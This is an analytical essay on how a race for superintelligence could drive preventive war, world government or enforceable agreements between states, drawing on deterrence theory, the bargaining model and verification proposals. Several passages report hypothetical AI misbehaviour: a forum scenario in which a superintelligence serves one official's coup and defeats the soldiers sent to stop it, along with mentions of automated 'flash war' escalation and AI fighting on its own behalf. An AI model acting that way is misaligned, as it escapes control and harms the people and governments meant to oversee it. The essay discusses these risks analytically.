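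Escalation is hard to control partly because the victim may not know who attacked. Karl Mueller of RAND, in his chapter of the volume by Kreps and colleagues, notes that nobody could bomb American data centres anonymously, but that a government confident of hiding a cyberattack has little reason to fear retaliation. A threat to respond in kind may also fail to deter an attack, because a state that is losing the race may be willing to sacrifice its own weaker AI industry to destroy the leader's. The leader would then have to threaten something worse, which makes a wider war more likely if the threat fails.

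In March 2026 Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain during its conflict with the United States. The attacks show that a government at war will treat data centres as targets. They are weak evidence about a peacetime attack on American or Chinese soil, because the war had already begun and neither the Emirates nor Bahrain has nuclear weapons.

Mazarr's broadest objection is that MAIM reverses the logic of nuclear deterrence. Mutual assured destruction kept the peace because neither superpower could gain by striking first, whereas MAIM requires both to stay ready to strike first against activity that may be ambiguous. Hendrycks and colleagues would rightly answer that early sabotage is far milder than a nuclear strike, but a cyberattack mild enough to be safe may also be too weak to stop a government that believes its survival depends on finishing its AI project.

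### Protection or vulnerability?

Mazarr proposes that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI programmes, improve their intelligence gathering, and keep investing so that neither falls decisively behind. He also proposes that they disperse and harden their AI infrastructure and prepare society to withstand AI-enabled attacks. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) likewise favours resilience over trying to win the AI race or slow it.

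This conflicts directly with MAIM, whose supporters want data centres to remain vulnerable. Mueller observes that a state cannot maximise both protection to deter attacks and vulnerability to reassure its rivals. He finds many protective measures attractive because a thicker wall or a spare power line threatens nobody. That is true if the rival fears an ordinary weapon, but if it fears the AI system itself, the security dilemma returns because anything that protects the project also protects the threat.

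Hardening also takes years, so a rival that expects the leader's data centres to be invulnerable in 2030 has a reason to attack in 2029. Governments could reduce this risk by protecting AI infrastructure early, before anyone thinks it is close to producing superintelligence, or by protecting it at about the same pace as their rivals.

Mazarr is less worried about a sudden attack because he expects superintelligence to emerge through a thousand small steps, over a long period and unevenly across fields, so that no single moment would give one country complete control. He may be right, but the worked example suggests that gradual progress is not enough by itself. A ten-year shift is gradual by the standards of AI but still fast enough to make bargaining fail if it ends in permanent dominance. His forecast is reassuring mainly because uneven progress would leave each state with some strengths,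 so neither would expect to lose everything.

### When is preventive attack most plausible?

Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, examine three scenarios for how pressure to attack might lead to war. They judge the probability of war low in absolute terms, but find that a state is more likely to go to war to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent someone else from gaining one.

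RAND published a later version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, which reaches the same conclusions. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, quotes its four main variables in his newsletter *Import AI 430* (2025): the kind of power shift leaders expect, how well an attack would work, what the attacker would lose, and whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable. The danger is greatest if leaders expect explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect change to be rapid and the first adopter of AGI to stay ahead.

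These variables correspond closely to the parts of the bargaining model. The last is easy to overlook because in the model the stronger state always takes whatever it can. But if leaders think a dominant rival would leave them alone, they have little reason to fight. Delaney suggests that the United States might earn some trust by building its AI to refuse to help overthrow foreign governments and to block any attempt to build a successor without the same rule. China would need to verify these restrictions and believe that no American official could remove them.

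The model also gives one reason a monopolist might be more likely to attack. Suppose a state with AGI has a 0.9 chance of winning a war now but expects only a 0.4 chance once its rival catches up. If war costs 5, fighting now is worth 13 and waiting is worth at most about 4, so the state gains about 9 by fighting. The declining state in the original example, which was trying to prevent a monopoly, gains only 6 by fighting at the same cost. A monopolist attacks from a position of strength, and its AI might also reduce the cost of attacking.

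Even a temporary AI lead could be dangerous. Followers who catch up quickly may escape permanent domination, but the leader can foresee their progress and might attack first to keep its lead. The United States did not attack the Soviet Union when only the Americans had the atomic bomb, but a state with AGI might be both stronger and better informed than the United States was then.

### Does it matter whether the danger is real?

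Mueller argues that beliefs about AGI will matter more than its actual effects, because governments act on what they believe. A leader who thinks a rival will soon be able to carry out a disarming strike could attack first, even if such a strike is impossible. Mueller cites Japan's decision to go to war in 1941, which was disastrous but looked better to its leaders than steady decline.

He thinks belief in a decisive AI race is far from universal. China might be content to wait while American companies make the discoveries, and then it could steal or copy the results and apply them better. In that case, it would want to protect its spies inside those companies, and attacking the companies would ruin its plan. China's leaders might also doubt that Washington could control an AGI built by a private laboratory. Mazarr similarly reports that most Chinese experts do not currently expect a moment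 of profound strategic disadvantage.

Mueller advises the leading state not to oversell AGI's military potential, though he admits that Washington has limited influence over this because AI companies make dramatic claims to attract investment. Clark sees a dilemma for government advisers. Telling leaders that AGI will transform the world may help them prepare, but it also gives them a motive for preventive attack. MAIM makes the dilemma worse because it works only if rivals take superintelligence seriously enough to sabotage projects to build it. Delaney notes that supporters of MAIM would want China to worry more.

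Sarah Kreps, another contributor to the volume, thinks uncertainty is more dangerous than capability. In the "pre-AGI zone", which she assumes will last 15 to 30 years, states cannot tell what their rivals have built or intend to do, so they assume the worst. She compares this to the years from 1945 to 1962, when the superpowers repeatedly came into crisis over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. Rapid, visible progress would shorten the dangerous period. Once AGI existed, governments could use it to simulate how a blockade or sanctions might escalate, and so misread one another less often.

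Miles Brundage, also writing there, expects the speed of AI progress to increase the danger. He predicts that by the end of 2027 computers will do almost every valuable computer-based task better and more cheaply than people. Cold War deterrence became fairly stable only after long work on strategy, diplomacy and military contacts. AI could transform a rival's position in weeks or months, leaving no time for such work. A government that believed its nuclear deterrent was about to become useless might feel it had to strike, even on incomplete information. Brundage also expects competitors to cut corners on safety, and warns of a "flash war" in which automated systems escalate before people understand what is happening.

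Kreps assumes that governments can see test results and the scale of each other's computing. A race gives them reasons to hide both, and American laboratories already withhold some of their strongest models from the public. Even if governments could see both, the bargaining model implies that clear information would prevent only wars that begin with a misjudgement. It may encourage wars that begin with a commitment problem, because a state that can see how far it will fall behind can better judge when to attack. Her proposal would work best if openness revealed that the race was close, but Brundage would have the better case if it revealed that one side was about to win permanently.

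Uncertainty can also restrain leaders. Mueller notes that they rarely take large risks knowingly, and a government that is unsure whether AGI will matter has a poor reason to start a war with a nuclear power. He expects major wars to remain the easiest conflicts to deter, because the damage they would do is obvious. Small and deniable attacks are harder to prevent, and any of them might escalate.

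### Fear, anger and overconfidence

In all these arguments, a government attacks because it fears it will be weaker later. Jacquelyn Schneider, an American political scientist who studies technology and war, has evidence that this is not usually how people decide to strike first. Her chapter in Hal Brands's 2026 edited book draws on experiments and wargames, some of them her own. Alnajar quotes her conclusion that "fear is far less likely to lead to preemption than anger or overconfidence".

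Schneider's finding is about pre-emption, in which leaders think an attack on them is imminent. Preventive war allows more time for calculation, and players in a wargame face no real losses. But if the pattern holds for governments, a frightened laggard may be more cautious than the bargaining model predicts. A state that has just gained AGI and trusts its predictions of an easy victory may be less cautious, which fits Burdette and Demelash's warning about monopolists. Sabotage, which Hendrycks and colleagues hope will frighten the leading state into restraint, could instead make it angry.

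## Could one state or a world authority replace anarchy?

Even if neither sabotage nor fear stops the leading state and it becomes far stronger than any rival, it would not yet rule other countries. The United States had no equal in 1998, yet it could not stop India and Pakistan from testing nuclear weapons that May. To rule other countries, a state must be able to give their governments orders and expect obedience in ordinary matters as well as in emergencies. Moving from superior strength to rule would take several steps, and AI would help with some far more than with others.

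### From a lead to rule

Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) describes how the first project to build AGI could become a world government without anyone planning it. The project's board would decide whose instructions the AI followed, and so would control the later systems that the AI helped build. After a large enough intelligence explosion, the project might automate almost the whole economy, raise an army very quickly, disarm other powers without bloodshed and prevent anyone else from building superintelligence. Forethought calls this speculative, and some of these tasks are much harder than others.

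The leading state would first have to block retaliation. AI might make it cheaper to hunt launchers and shoot down missiles, but the state still could not rehearse the attack.

The leading state would next have to make its rival disarm. A threat works best if the target expects decent treatment after giving in, and governments have little historical reason to expect it. Muammar Gaddafi gave up Libya's nuclear programme in 2003, and eight years later NATO aircraft helped rebels overthrow him. North Korea has cited his fate as a reason to keep its own weapons. AI could help the leading state map its rival's arsenal, so that the rival could not surrender half of it and hide the rest, but it would do little to ease the rival's fear of what would happen after it disarmed.

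The leader must then stop the rival from rebuilding. The Treaty of Versailles limited the German army to 100,000 men, and Allied inspectors stayed until 1927, but Germany secretly trained pilots and tank crews in the Soviet Union. AI could greatly reduce the labour needed for surveillance. East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, employed about 91,000 people full time in 1989, roughly one for every 180 inhabitants. At that ratio, watching 8 billion people would take about 44 million officers, but software that reads messages and recognises faces could do much of their work. Delaney adds that a leader could use its AI to interfere with its rivals' AI research while building up an economic and then a military advantage.

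Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, however, expect better algorithms to let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware in the long run. A supervisor would then have to monitor ordinary computers as well as large data centres. Supervision also requires the political will to act on violations. The victors of 1918 lost the will to enforce the Treaty of Versailles, and better surveillance would not have restored it.

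Governing the defeated country is the most demanding step. James Quinlivan of RAND estimated in 1995 that restoring order in a hostile country can take 20 soldiers and police officers for every 1,000 inhabitants. For China that would mean 28 million, about twenty times the number of Americans on active duty. Empires have usually saved manpower by recruiting local people. In the early twentieth century, about a thousand senior officials of the Indian Civil Service ran a country of some 300 million, because Indians did nearly all the other work of government.

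AI might replace many of a state's clerks and police officers. *Democracy Dies With The Rifleman*, a forum essay, suggests that robot soldiers may follow orders that human soldiers would refuse, and that a state may find and destroy dissenters fairly cheaply. But the essay also predicts that individual hackers and saboteurs will still be able to disrupt large systems. People will report saboteurs if they accept their rulers, but may hide them if they don't. Legitimacy, the belief that a ruler has a right to command, would therefore still be useful, though a ruler with enough machines could survive with less of it.

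AI also does not guarantee that a dominant state would stay united. Genghis Khan's heirs inherited an empire that no outsider could defeat, but within forty years of his death they were fighting one another for it.

A state need not take all four steps. It could forbid other countries to build superintelligence, inspect them for compliance, and leave their courts, taxes and schools alone. In Krasner's terms, they would keep their legal sovereignty and lose only part of their Vattelian sovereignty. This would require far fewer resources than governing them, but it would still be hierarchy, at least on the subject the dominant state cared about most.

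### Bostrom's singleton

Nick Bostrom's term for a world without anarchy is a "singleton", which *What is a Singleton?* (2006) defines as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. The agency must be able to prevent any internal or external threat to its supremacy and to control the main features of its domain, such as taxation and the division of territory. It could be a democratic world republic, a dictatorship, a lasting alliance that acts as one, or an AI. The definition does not specify how the agency treats people or how often it uses its powers.

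Bostrom thought a singleton could end arms races, stop companies and countries from cutting corners on safety, and divide resources in space without a scramble for them. But nobody outside it could correct its mistakes. Zweibelson (2023), in *The Singleton Paradox*, uses the word more narrowly, for an AI that takes over central decisions for whole societies. He thinks such an AI could either free humanity from war or set off a catastrophic one.

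Palladium's *God Hates Singletons* (2023) rejects the idea. A superintelligence could become a singleton only if it held itself together as one rational agent. The essay claims that mathematical theory rules this out in many circumstances, and that self-improving machines would instead form a new ecosystem of competitors. The warning against assuming unity is reasonable, but a singleton does not need perfect unity. Some human governments have lasted for centuries without proof that their officials would stay loyal.

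### Would a state try?

Mearsheimer believes that oceans prevent global hegemony because armies have great trouble crossing them to fight a great power on its own ground. In his view, a state can at best dominate its own region. The encyclopedia article *Offensive realism* reports Christopher Layne's objection that water apparently holds back the United States but not the distant powers that might threaten it. If states seek as much power as they can get, a regional hegemon should keep seeking more.

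In *Offensive realism and the insecure structure of the international system*, Maurizio Tinnirello applies the theory to AI. He begins with the widespread hope that AI will serve all humanity, including Bostrom's principle that people should develop superintelligence only for the common good. He objects that states develop technology under anarchy, so each must assume that its rivals will turn AI into a weapon. If superintelligence also removed the practical barriers to global hegemony, a state would be safest if it alone held the technology, and a government that didn't try to get it first would be trusting its survival to others. The structure of the international system would therefore push states to seek hegemony, whatever ethical principles their scientists had signed.

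*AI and the Probability of Conflict* reaches a milder conclusion from the same theory. It describes two power-maximising countries, a Hegemon and a Challenger, that are both developing AGI. Across several scenarios, it finds that AGI that does what its builders intend would not greatly increase the probability of conflict.

A simple calculation shows how one theory can support both views. Suppose a state has a 90 percent chance of surviving the century if it leaves things as they are, 99 percent if it wins global hegemony, and 20 percent if it tries and fails. A bid then improves its safety only if the chance of success is above 89 percent (0.70/0.79). If the state expects its rival to make a bid, and its chance of surviving without making its own falls to 50 percent, the threshold drops to 38 percent. Tinnirello's argument is therefore much stronger when governments already believe that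 somebody is about to win.

### A coalition that sets the rules

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, proposed in his essay series *Situational Awareness* (June 2024) that a coalition of the United States and other democracies build superintelligence first and keep well ahead of China. Part of his reason was safety. Rendall and colleagues quote his claim that "a healthy lead gives us room to maneuver", because a leader could use some of its lead to make the systems safe. Once the coalition was clearly going to win, it would offer to share the peaceful benefits with China and other adversaries and let them keep control of their internal affairs if they accepted rules on safety and on the spread of the technology.

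Rendall and colleagues object that China might attack before the coalition had won. Even if it did not, the coalition would have to frighten China into accepting the rules, or disarm it and overthrow its government without unbearable losses. They also object that the plan assumes the United States would use its lead for safety, whereas the Trump administration has announced that it wants "global AI dominance" and has shown little concern about whether superintelligence would do what people intend.

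The coalition's promise not to interfere also faces the commitment problem, because once the coalition was sure to win, China could no longer punish it for breaking the promise.

Aschenbrenner feared that superintelligence would let a dictatorship last indefinitely, but an American monopoly could also produce a dictator at home. *By Strong Default, ASI Will End Liberal Democracy*, another forum essay, describes a scenario in which DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, builds the first superintelligence and the programme's head decides to seize power. The president sends soldiers to capture the data centres, but the system defeats them, and DARPA refuses when Congress demands that it hand over control. The scenario depends on the system obeying one official and on nobody else having anything comparable. Both are design choices, at least early on. In *How to make the future better*, the philosopher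 William MacAskill suggests restricting uses of AI that would assist a coup and buying military AI from several suppliers.

Forethought wants the coalition's members to check one another, so that if one became authoritarian, the others could oppose it. Members would run the project under an interim agreement and renegotiate it after a fixed number of years. This arrangement is modeled on Intelsat, the American-led satellite consortium, which began in 1964 under an interim agreement that its members replaced in 1973. Votes would be weighted, because giving each country one vote would give each of about a hundred small countries at least a hundred times as much voting power per person as the United States. The weights would also be fixed, because a country might otherwise gain votes by rapidly creating digital citizens. Forethought admits that fixed weights could eventually become very disproportionate.

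The coalition would exclude dictatorships. Forethought cites a survey of 24 countries in which 64 percent of people thought that rule by a strong leader or the military would be a good way to govern, compared with 31 percent in the countries most likely to join. It also argues that going from one ruler to a hundred million represented people matters far more than going from a hundred million to eight billion. That argument is harder to accept for people outside the coalition, who would live under a government in which they had no vote. Forethought itself expects that excluded states might steal the AI models, neglect safety or attack. It therefore wants these states to receive large benefits and credible reassurances about their sovereignty, but it does not explain how a project able to dominate the world could make those reassurances credible.

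A project under the United Nations would include more of these states. In Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like*, MacAskill tentatively prefers the smaller coalition because it is more feasible and could not stall in the Security Council. But he thinks it would have less legitimacy and be less likely to include China, and leaving China out could lead to a race or a war.

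### Hierarchy as a bargain

The American political scientist David Lake would question whether a dominant AI power would be so new. In *Hierarchy in International Relations* (2009), he argued that states already live in hierarchies of different degrees. Security relations range from ordinary diplomacy, through spheres of influence in which a country may not ally with outsiders, to protectorates that hand over their defence to another state. Economic relations range from market exchange to dependency.

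Lake thinks these relations rest on a bargain. The dominant state provides order, such as protection from invasion and reliable rules for trade, and subordinate states obey within limits and regard its commands as legitimate. The dominant state has to restrain itself, because subordinates will not accept its authority if they expect it to abuse them. Lake used the number of American troops stationed in a country, relative to its population, as one measure of hierarchy. Countries more subordinate to the United States spent less of their income on defence, traded more openly and were more likely to join its wars.

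AI could strengthen this bargain. A leading state could protect its allies' power grids against cyberattack and give them medicines and software that they could not develop themselves. But AI might also weaken the dominant state's reason to keep its side. Suppose an ally's obedience is worth 6 units of resources to the dominant state. Providing order uses 3 units and forcing the ally to obey uses 5, so the state gains 3 from the bargain and only 1 from force. If AI reduces the resources needed to 2 for order and 1 for force, the state gains 4 from the bargain and 5 from force. It then does better by forcing the ally to obey and giving it nothing in return, even though providing order would take fewer resources.

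Allies are safest while the leading state still needs something from them. At present it needs their chip-making machines, bases and markets. Allies could trade these for a share in decisions, but only before AI lets the leading state do without them.

### Does anarchy end by itself?

In *Why a World State is Inevitable* (2003), Alexander Wendt argued that a world state would eventually replace anarchy. He defined it as a state with a global monopoly on the legitimate use of organised violence, and thought it might emerge within a century or two. In his account, technology makes war steadily more destructive, which pushes people into larger political units. People and states also struggle to be recognised as equals with rights, and a state that denies others this recognition faces resistance until it gives way. Wendt expected this struggle to lead states to form a society with shared rules,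 then to adopt collective security, and finally to accept a common authority, under which national governments could survive.

Critics object most to the word "inevitable". Vaughn Shannon replied in 2005 that Wendt, who had earlier argued that anarchy is what states make of it, now left states no choice. The historical trend is mixed. The number of independent political communities has fallen enormously over three thousand years, but United Nations membership has grown from 51 in 1945 to 193 today. Peoples seeking recognition have often demanded a state of their own.

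AI could both strengthen and weaken Wendt's argument. More destructive weapons would increase the pressure towards a common authority. But Wendt thought that a world empire would be unstable because its subjects would keep fighting for recognition, and that only a world state that recognised everyone could last. If surveillance and robot police made revolt hopeless, an empire could also last, and the process Wendt relied on would end in despotism.

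### Mutual restraint

Deudney calls the mutual restraint he favours "negarchy". He regards it as a third ordering principle beside anarchy and hierarchy, in which the parties have no master but accept authorities that restrain them all. His main example is the United States between 1787 and the Civil War. The member states gave up the right to make war and treaties separately, but they kept their own militias and the federal government had only a small army, so each could check the others. The arrangement lasted more than seventy years and then collapsed in the dispute over slavery, so mutual restraint can fail when the parties disagree about something fundamental.

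Deudney and Devanshu Singh applied this tradition to superintelligence in a 2024 essay. They treat its control as a constitutional problem, much like the old republican problem of how people can be safe from a power far stronger than any of them. The difficulty is how powerful a superintelligence would be. Rendall and colleagues quote Deudney and Singh's remark that it "would have the powers that humans have traditionally ascribed to gods and God". Checks between branches of government work because each branch can resist the others. By the same reasoning, if nobody could resist a superintelligence, written limits on its owner would be nearly worthless. The restraints would have to come earlier, while several states could still prevent any one of them from building it alone.

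*The AI stack's architecture is a constitution. It's being written without us* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2026) makes a related case for keeping control of AI divided inside democracies. It argues that the United States can beat China in developing advanced AI but not in centralising power, which an authoritarian government can do more easily and without giving up anything at home. The argument is convincing about what democracies should want to preserve, but it does not show that a divided system would win a race in which a single large project had the advantage.

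### A convention before the lead becomes decisive

In *A global convention to govern the intelligence explosion*, published by Forethought in January 2026, MacAskill proposes that the United States commit in advance to pausing frontier AI development for one month when an intelligence explosion appears to be starting. A panel of experts would decide when that point had come, based on technical tests and on investment and economic data. During the pause, delegates would draft treaties on AI development, new weapons, resources in space, the protection of democracy and the rights of digital beings. Other countries could send delegates if they verifiably paused too.

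The main idea is the timing of the convention. If it met too early, politicians would not take the danger seriously. If it met too late, one country might already be too strong to need anyone's agreement. At the right moment, other states would still have influence because they could threaten to steal AI models, withhold essential equipment or even use nuclear weapons. The delegates could also ask much better AI systems for advice.

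MacAskill expects that the United States would still make most of the decisions, as it did when governments drafted the UN Charter. He recognises that a leader about to win has little reason to stop, but argues that a pause would lower the risk of theft or attack and that politicians have their own reasons to fear an intelligence explosion. He also concedes that his plan suits an intelligence explosion lasting months or a few years, since one lasting days would be over before delegates could meet.

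A one-month pause is long compared with a lead of three or four months, which is roughly how far open models trail closed ones. But Forethought argues that America's real advantage over China is having about nine times as much AI compute, and the United States would still have those chips after a pause. It is harder to know whether the treaties would bind a country that became dominant a year later. MacAskill suggests that the parties could agree to continue development through a joint project. This would give other states some control over the source of American power, which would protect them much better than a signed treaty but would be much harder for the United States to accept for the same reason.

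### Tyranny or rivalry?

People who would accept a world authority usually do so because they find rivalry between states intolerable. Rendall and colleagues think nuclear deterrence is almost certain to fail in the long run. Carayannis and Draper argue in *Optimising peace through a Universal Global Peace Treaty* (2022) that superintelligence would be an existential danger if it emerged while war was still normal, because a state might use it to fight for world domination or the system might fight on its own behalf. Hendrycks and colleagues fear that officials in a race would accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI rather than fall behind. A single authority could slow AI development without worrying that a competitor would overtake it.

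Those who fear tyranny more can point to how past tyrannies ended. Foreign armies destroyed Nazi Germany. Stalin and Mao died, and their successors relaxed the terror. Romanian soldiers changed sides in 1989. A world government would have no foreign enemies, and its people would have nowhere to flee. Its machines would not change sides, and an AI could go on applying a dead ruler's instructions. *The Enlightened Absolutists* describes a state that uses AI to watch and predict its people so closely that it can control them. In 2008, before modern AI, the economist Bryan Caplan guessed that there was a 5 percent chance that a world totalitarian government would arise within the next thousand years and last at least another thousand.

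Suppose a world authority would remove every danger of rivalry between states but had a 20 percent chance of becoming a permanent tyranny, as bad as the catastrophe that rivalry could cause. Over a century, the authority would be safer if rivalry carried an annual risk of catastrophe above about 0.22 percent (1 − 0.8^(1/100)). Over a thousand years, the threshold falls to about 0.02 percent. Anyone who cares mainly about the distant future and thinks rivalry will stay dangerous therefore has a serious argument for world government.

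The comparison changes if states can wait, because they can form a world government later but could not undo a permanent tyranny. If continued rivalry carries a 0.5 percent annual risk of catastrophe, waiting ten years carries a risk of about 5 percent. The wait is worthwhile if ten years of experience with checks and inspections would cut the risk of tyranny from 20 percent to 10. If the annual risk is 2 percent, the ten-year risk is about 18 percent, which outweighs that reduction.

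A race for superintelligence could push the annual risk well above 2 percent for a few years, which favours acting quickly. But a single state that tried to seize world power would risk starting a war, and if it succeeded it might rule as a tyranny with no rivals left to check it. An agreement limited to the most dangerous AI projects, with several states able to inspect and stop them, would reduce the danger of rivalry without creating a world ruler. It would do less than a world government could, and it would work only if the parties could detect cheating and respond in time.

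## Could AI make agreements between rivals enforceable?

States already keep some agreements even though no authority above them enforces the terms. The same governments deal with each other year after year, so each can respond to cheating by withdrawing its own cooperation. AI could make cheating easier to detect, and it might let governments bind themselves in ways that are impossible today. It could also make the gain from a single act of cheating so large that the threat of later punishment would not deter it.

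### Cooperation without an enforcer

The political scientist Robert Axelrod studied this problem through the prisoner's dilemma. In this game, each of two players does better by cheating, whatever the other does, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both cheat. Around 1980, Axelrod invited game theorists to submit computer programs that would play the game against one another many times. The winner, Tit for Tat, cooperated on the first move and then copied its opponent's previous move.

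In *The Evolution of Cooperation* (1984), Axelrod found the same pattern in the trenches of the First World War. British and German units that faced each other for months often avoided shooting to kill, because each could retaliate the next day. Generals broke these truces by ordering raids, which soldiers could not easily fake.

Institutions of the kind Keohane studied help states cooperate by spelling out what counts as cheating, checking for it, and linking agreements so that a government that breaks one is trusted less in others. The World Trade Organization has no police, so a country that wins a case there can only raise its own trade barriers against the loser, but the threat of this is often enough to secure compliance.

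### How much the future has to count

Suppose that in each round a player earns 5 if it cheats while the other cooperates, 3 if both cooperate, 1 if both cheat, and 0 if it cooperates while the other cheats. Each player values the next round at a fraction δ of the present one. Both cooperate until one cheats, and after that neither cooperates again.

A player who always cooperates earns 3 + 3δ + 3δ² + …, or 3/(1 − δ). A player who cheats earns 5 now and 1 in every later round, or 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Multiplying both totals by (1 − δ) shows that cooperating earns at least as much as cheating when 3 ≥ 5 − 4δ, which means δ must be at least 0.5.

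The general formula uses T for the payoff from cheating, R for mutual cooperation and P for mutual cheating. If the cheater profits for k rounds before the other side responds, the same algebra gives:

δ^k ≥ (T − R)/(T − P)

| What cheating brings | Smallest δ at which cooperation holds |
|---|---|
| Pays 5, seen at once | 0.5 |
| Pays 5, unseen for two rounds | 0.71 |
| Pays 50, seen at once | 0.96 |
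| Pays 50, unseen for two rounds | 0.98 |
| Wins outright and for good | None |

In the last row, the cheater collects 5 every round forever. That is worth 5/(1 − δ), which is more than 3/(1 − δ) however much the player cares about the future.

The value of δ depends on patience and on the chance that the two sides will still be dealing with each other. If a government values next year at 0.95 of this year, but thinks there is a 30 percent chance each year that its rival will become able to ignore it, its δ is 0.95 × 0.7, or about 0.67. It would keep an agreement if both sides could detect cheating immediately, but not if cheating could stay hidden for two years.

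The formula can also be used to calculate how quickly inspectors must detect cheating to deter it. Suppose both governments value next year's payoffs at 0.9 of this year's and the gains from cheating arrive steadily. Cheating with a payoff of 5 is then worthwhile only if it stays hidden for more than about six and a half years, but with a payoff of 50, five months is enough. An agreement on advanced AI could therefore need much faster inspection than most arms treaties have had.

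### The dead zone

The political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in their chapter of the volume by Kreps and colleagues, argue that AI is unusually hard to inspect. In their account, it matters how easily an outsider can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones and how deeply the technology is integrated into the rest of the economy and the armed forces.

Limits on military AI would be harder to verify than limits on warships or nuclear weapons. Inspectors can usually tell a warship from a merchant ship by looking. Civilian and military nuclear programmes are harder to tell apart, but nuclear work happens in a few dedicated places, so a government can admit inspectors to a power station without revealing much about its army. Military AI is hard to distinguish from civilian AI, and both are used in many places. The same model might schedule deliveries or coordinate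 drones, and to find out which, an inspector might need to see the code, the training data and how the owner uses the system. That would expose commercial and military secrets unrelated to the agreement. Vaynman and Volpe call this combination a "dead zone" for arms control, and they think proposals to copy the International Atomic Energy Agency will fail because of it.

AI may also move other weapons into the dead zone by making them harder to distinguish from civilian technology. A warship without a crew needs no cabins or life-support systems, so it could look like an automated cargo vessel. In the 2020 war over Nagorno-Karabakh, the combatants quickly turned commercial drones into weapons.

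Governments can sometimes restore the difference. In the 1960s the superpowers deployed long-range missiles and space rockets in much the same way. By the 1970s they had put missiles in hardened underground silos, where they could survive an attack, and kept space rockets above ground, where they could lift heavier loads. These choices helped inspectors tell the two apart, though neither government made them for that reason.

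### A cartel of states and companies

Vaynman and Volpe propose a cartel of the leading AI states and companies that would deliberately draw a similar line. Members would run military AI on distinct chips and isolated networks, build in digital watermarks, and make its reasoning open to audit. They would sell advanced military AI only to countries that accepted the same standards. The proposal is modeled on the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members coordinate their nuclear exports and kept sensitive technology from India until they granted it an exemption in 2008.

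Companies would join for commercial reasons. Certified wood sells for more, and some large retailers stock nothing else. American chemical firms accepted the Chemical Weapons Convention partly because exclusion from regulated markets could have cost them $600 million a year. Governments could offer AI companies large military contracts and pay some of their compliance costs.

Watermarks identify only the systems of states that comply, so a state that wanted to hide a military system would leave the watermark off. Vaynman and Volpe answer that early commitments make later concealment harder, as Iran found when it tried to hide nuclear work after accepting inspections. Their argument is reasonable for physical plants but weaker for software, which leaves fewer traces.

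They also state when the cartel would fail, and their conditions correspond to the terms of the formula. For the cartel to hold, a secret advantage must be short-lived, which keeps k small, and modest, which keeps T small. They assume that the major powers will reach AI milestones at about the same time and that breakthroughs will be fairly public. They concede that no such agreement would be possible if one state could use AGI to eliminate its rivals. The cartel is therefore a plan for managing ordinary military competition, and it would do little about a decisive strategic advantage.

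### Guarantees built into chips

Inspectors would need to see less if the hardware could reliably record how it was used. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) proposes putting a second processor beside each advanced AI chip, inside a tamper-resistant case. This processor would track what the chip computed and issue signed statements about it, for example that a training run had stayed below an agreed size. A rival could check the signature without seeing the model or the data. The processor could also enforce rules by blocking forbidden computations, and it would accept new rules only if all or most of the participating governments had signed them.

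Rivals would first have to trust the device. Some experts suspect that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two American encryption standards, so a Chinese official would have reason to fear a hidden flaw. The two countries could design the device together and justify each choice to one another. Or each could supply its own security processor, and the device would lock if their outputs differed, so either country could rely on its own processor.

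Inspectors would also have to watch the factories and test a random sample of finished devices. If they tested one in a thousand and a cheat slipped in 1,000 altered devices, they would have a 63 percent chance of finding at least one (1 − 0.999^1000). With 5,000 altered devices, the chance would exceed 99 percent. But a thief might need only one altered device to smuggle out a powerful model, and inspectors would have a one-in-a-thousand chance of finding it. The method is therefore much better at preventing large secret training projects than at preventing theft. Inspectors would also need to find stockpiles of ordinary chips.

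Aarne and Petrie compare devices that only report violations with devices that enforce the agreement. If the devices only report, a state can break the agreement at any time, but its rival will notice and can do the same, so cheating first gains little. Enforcement prevents a sudden exit, but a state that secretly learned to bypass the enforcement could get ahead while its rivals' own chips still restricted them. Aarne and Petrie therefore expect reporting to be more stable, unless a violation lasting only hours could be decisive.

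They also estimate when two racing states would prefer an agreement. If winning is worth 1.5 times as much as the present balance, and the first to defect would win 75 percent of the time, a risk of catastrophe of roughly 10 percent during the race is enough to make both comply. A simple check, which counts defeat and catastrophe as worth nothing, gives a similar 11 percent (1 − 1/(0.75 × 1.5)). The result is very sensitive to how much the states value winning. If winning were worth three times the present balance and the first defector won 95 percent of the time, the risk would have to exceed 65 percent.

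### Balance of power or sovereignty?

Such devices could support two promises. The first, a *balance of power guarantee*, would stop any major state from getting too far ahead in AI. States could cap the size of training runs or the total computing power in data centres, share their best models, or give each bloc a veto over new training runs. Caps on computing would be fairly easy to check, but a state that found better algorithms could still pull ahead without breaking them.

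Under a *sovereignty guarantee*, a state could pull ahead but would promise not to use AI to threaten other states' independence, especially by undermining their nuclear deterrents. It might give up certain kinds of missile defence, as the superpowers did in 1972, or deploy autonomous weapons designed to refuse orders to attack. The leading state would much prefer this promise because it could keep nearly all the economic benefits of its lead.

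A lagging state has good reason to insist on the first kind. Nobody can list in advance every invention that might expose a submarine, so inspectors would eventually have to monitor the leader's whole research system. By the time a dangerous invention appeared, the lagging state would also be much weaker and less able to demand a new agreement.

### How could a leading state show restraint?

A sovereignty guarantee depends on the leading state keeping its word, and the bargaining model of war shows why a declining state would doubt that it will. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines how the United States might persuade its rivals that it would not threaten their survival even if it could.

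They find that a government cannot prove its good intentions with expensive gestures made in advance. In a simplified version of their argument, domination is worth 100 to an aggressive government and nothing to a restrained one, and a preventive war would cost either of them 20. A restrained government would pay up to 20 to prove its good intentions and avoid the war. An aggressive government would pay up to 120 to give the same impression, because it would avoid the war and dominate later. It would therefore match any amount a restrained government was willing to spend.

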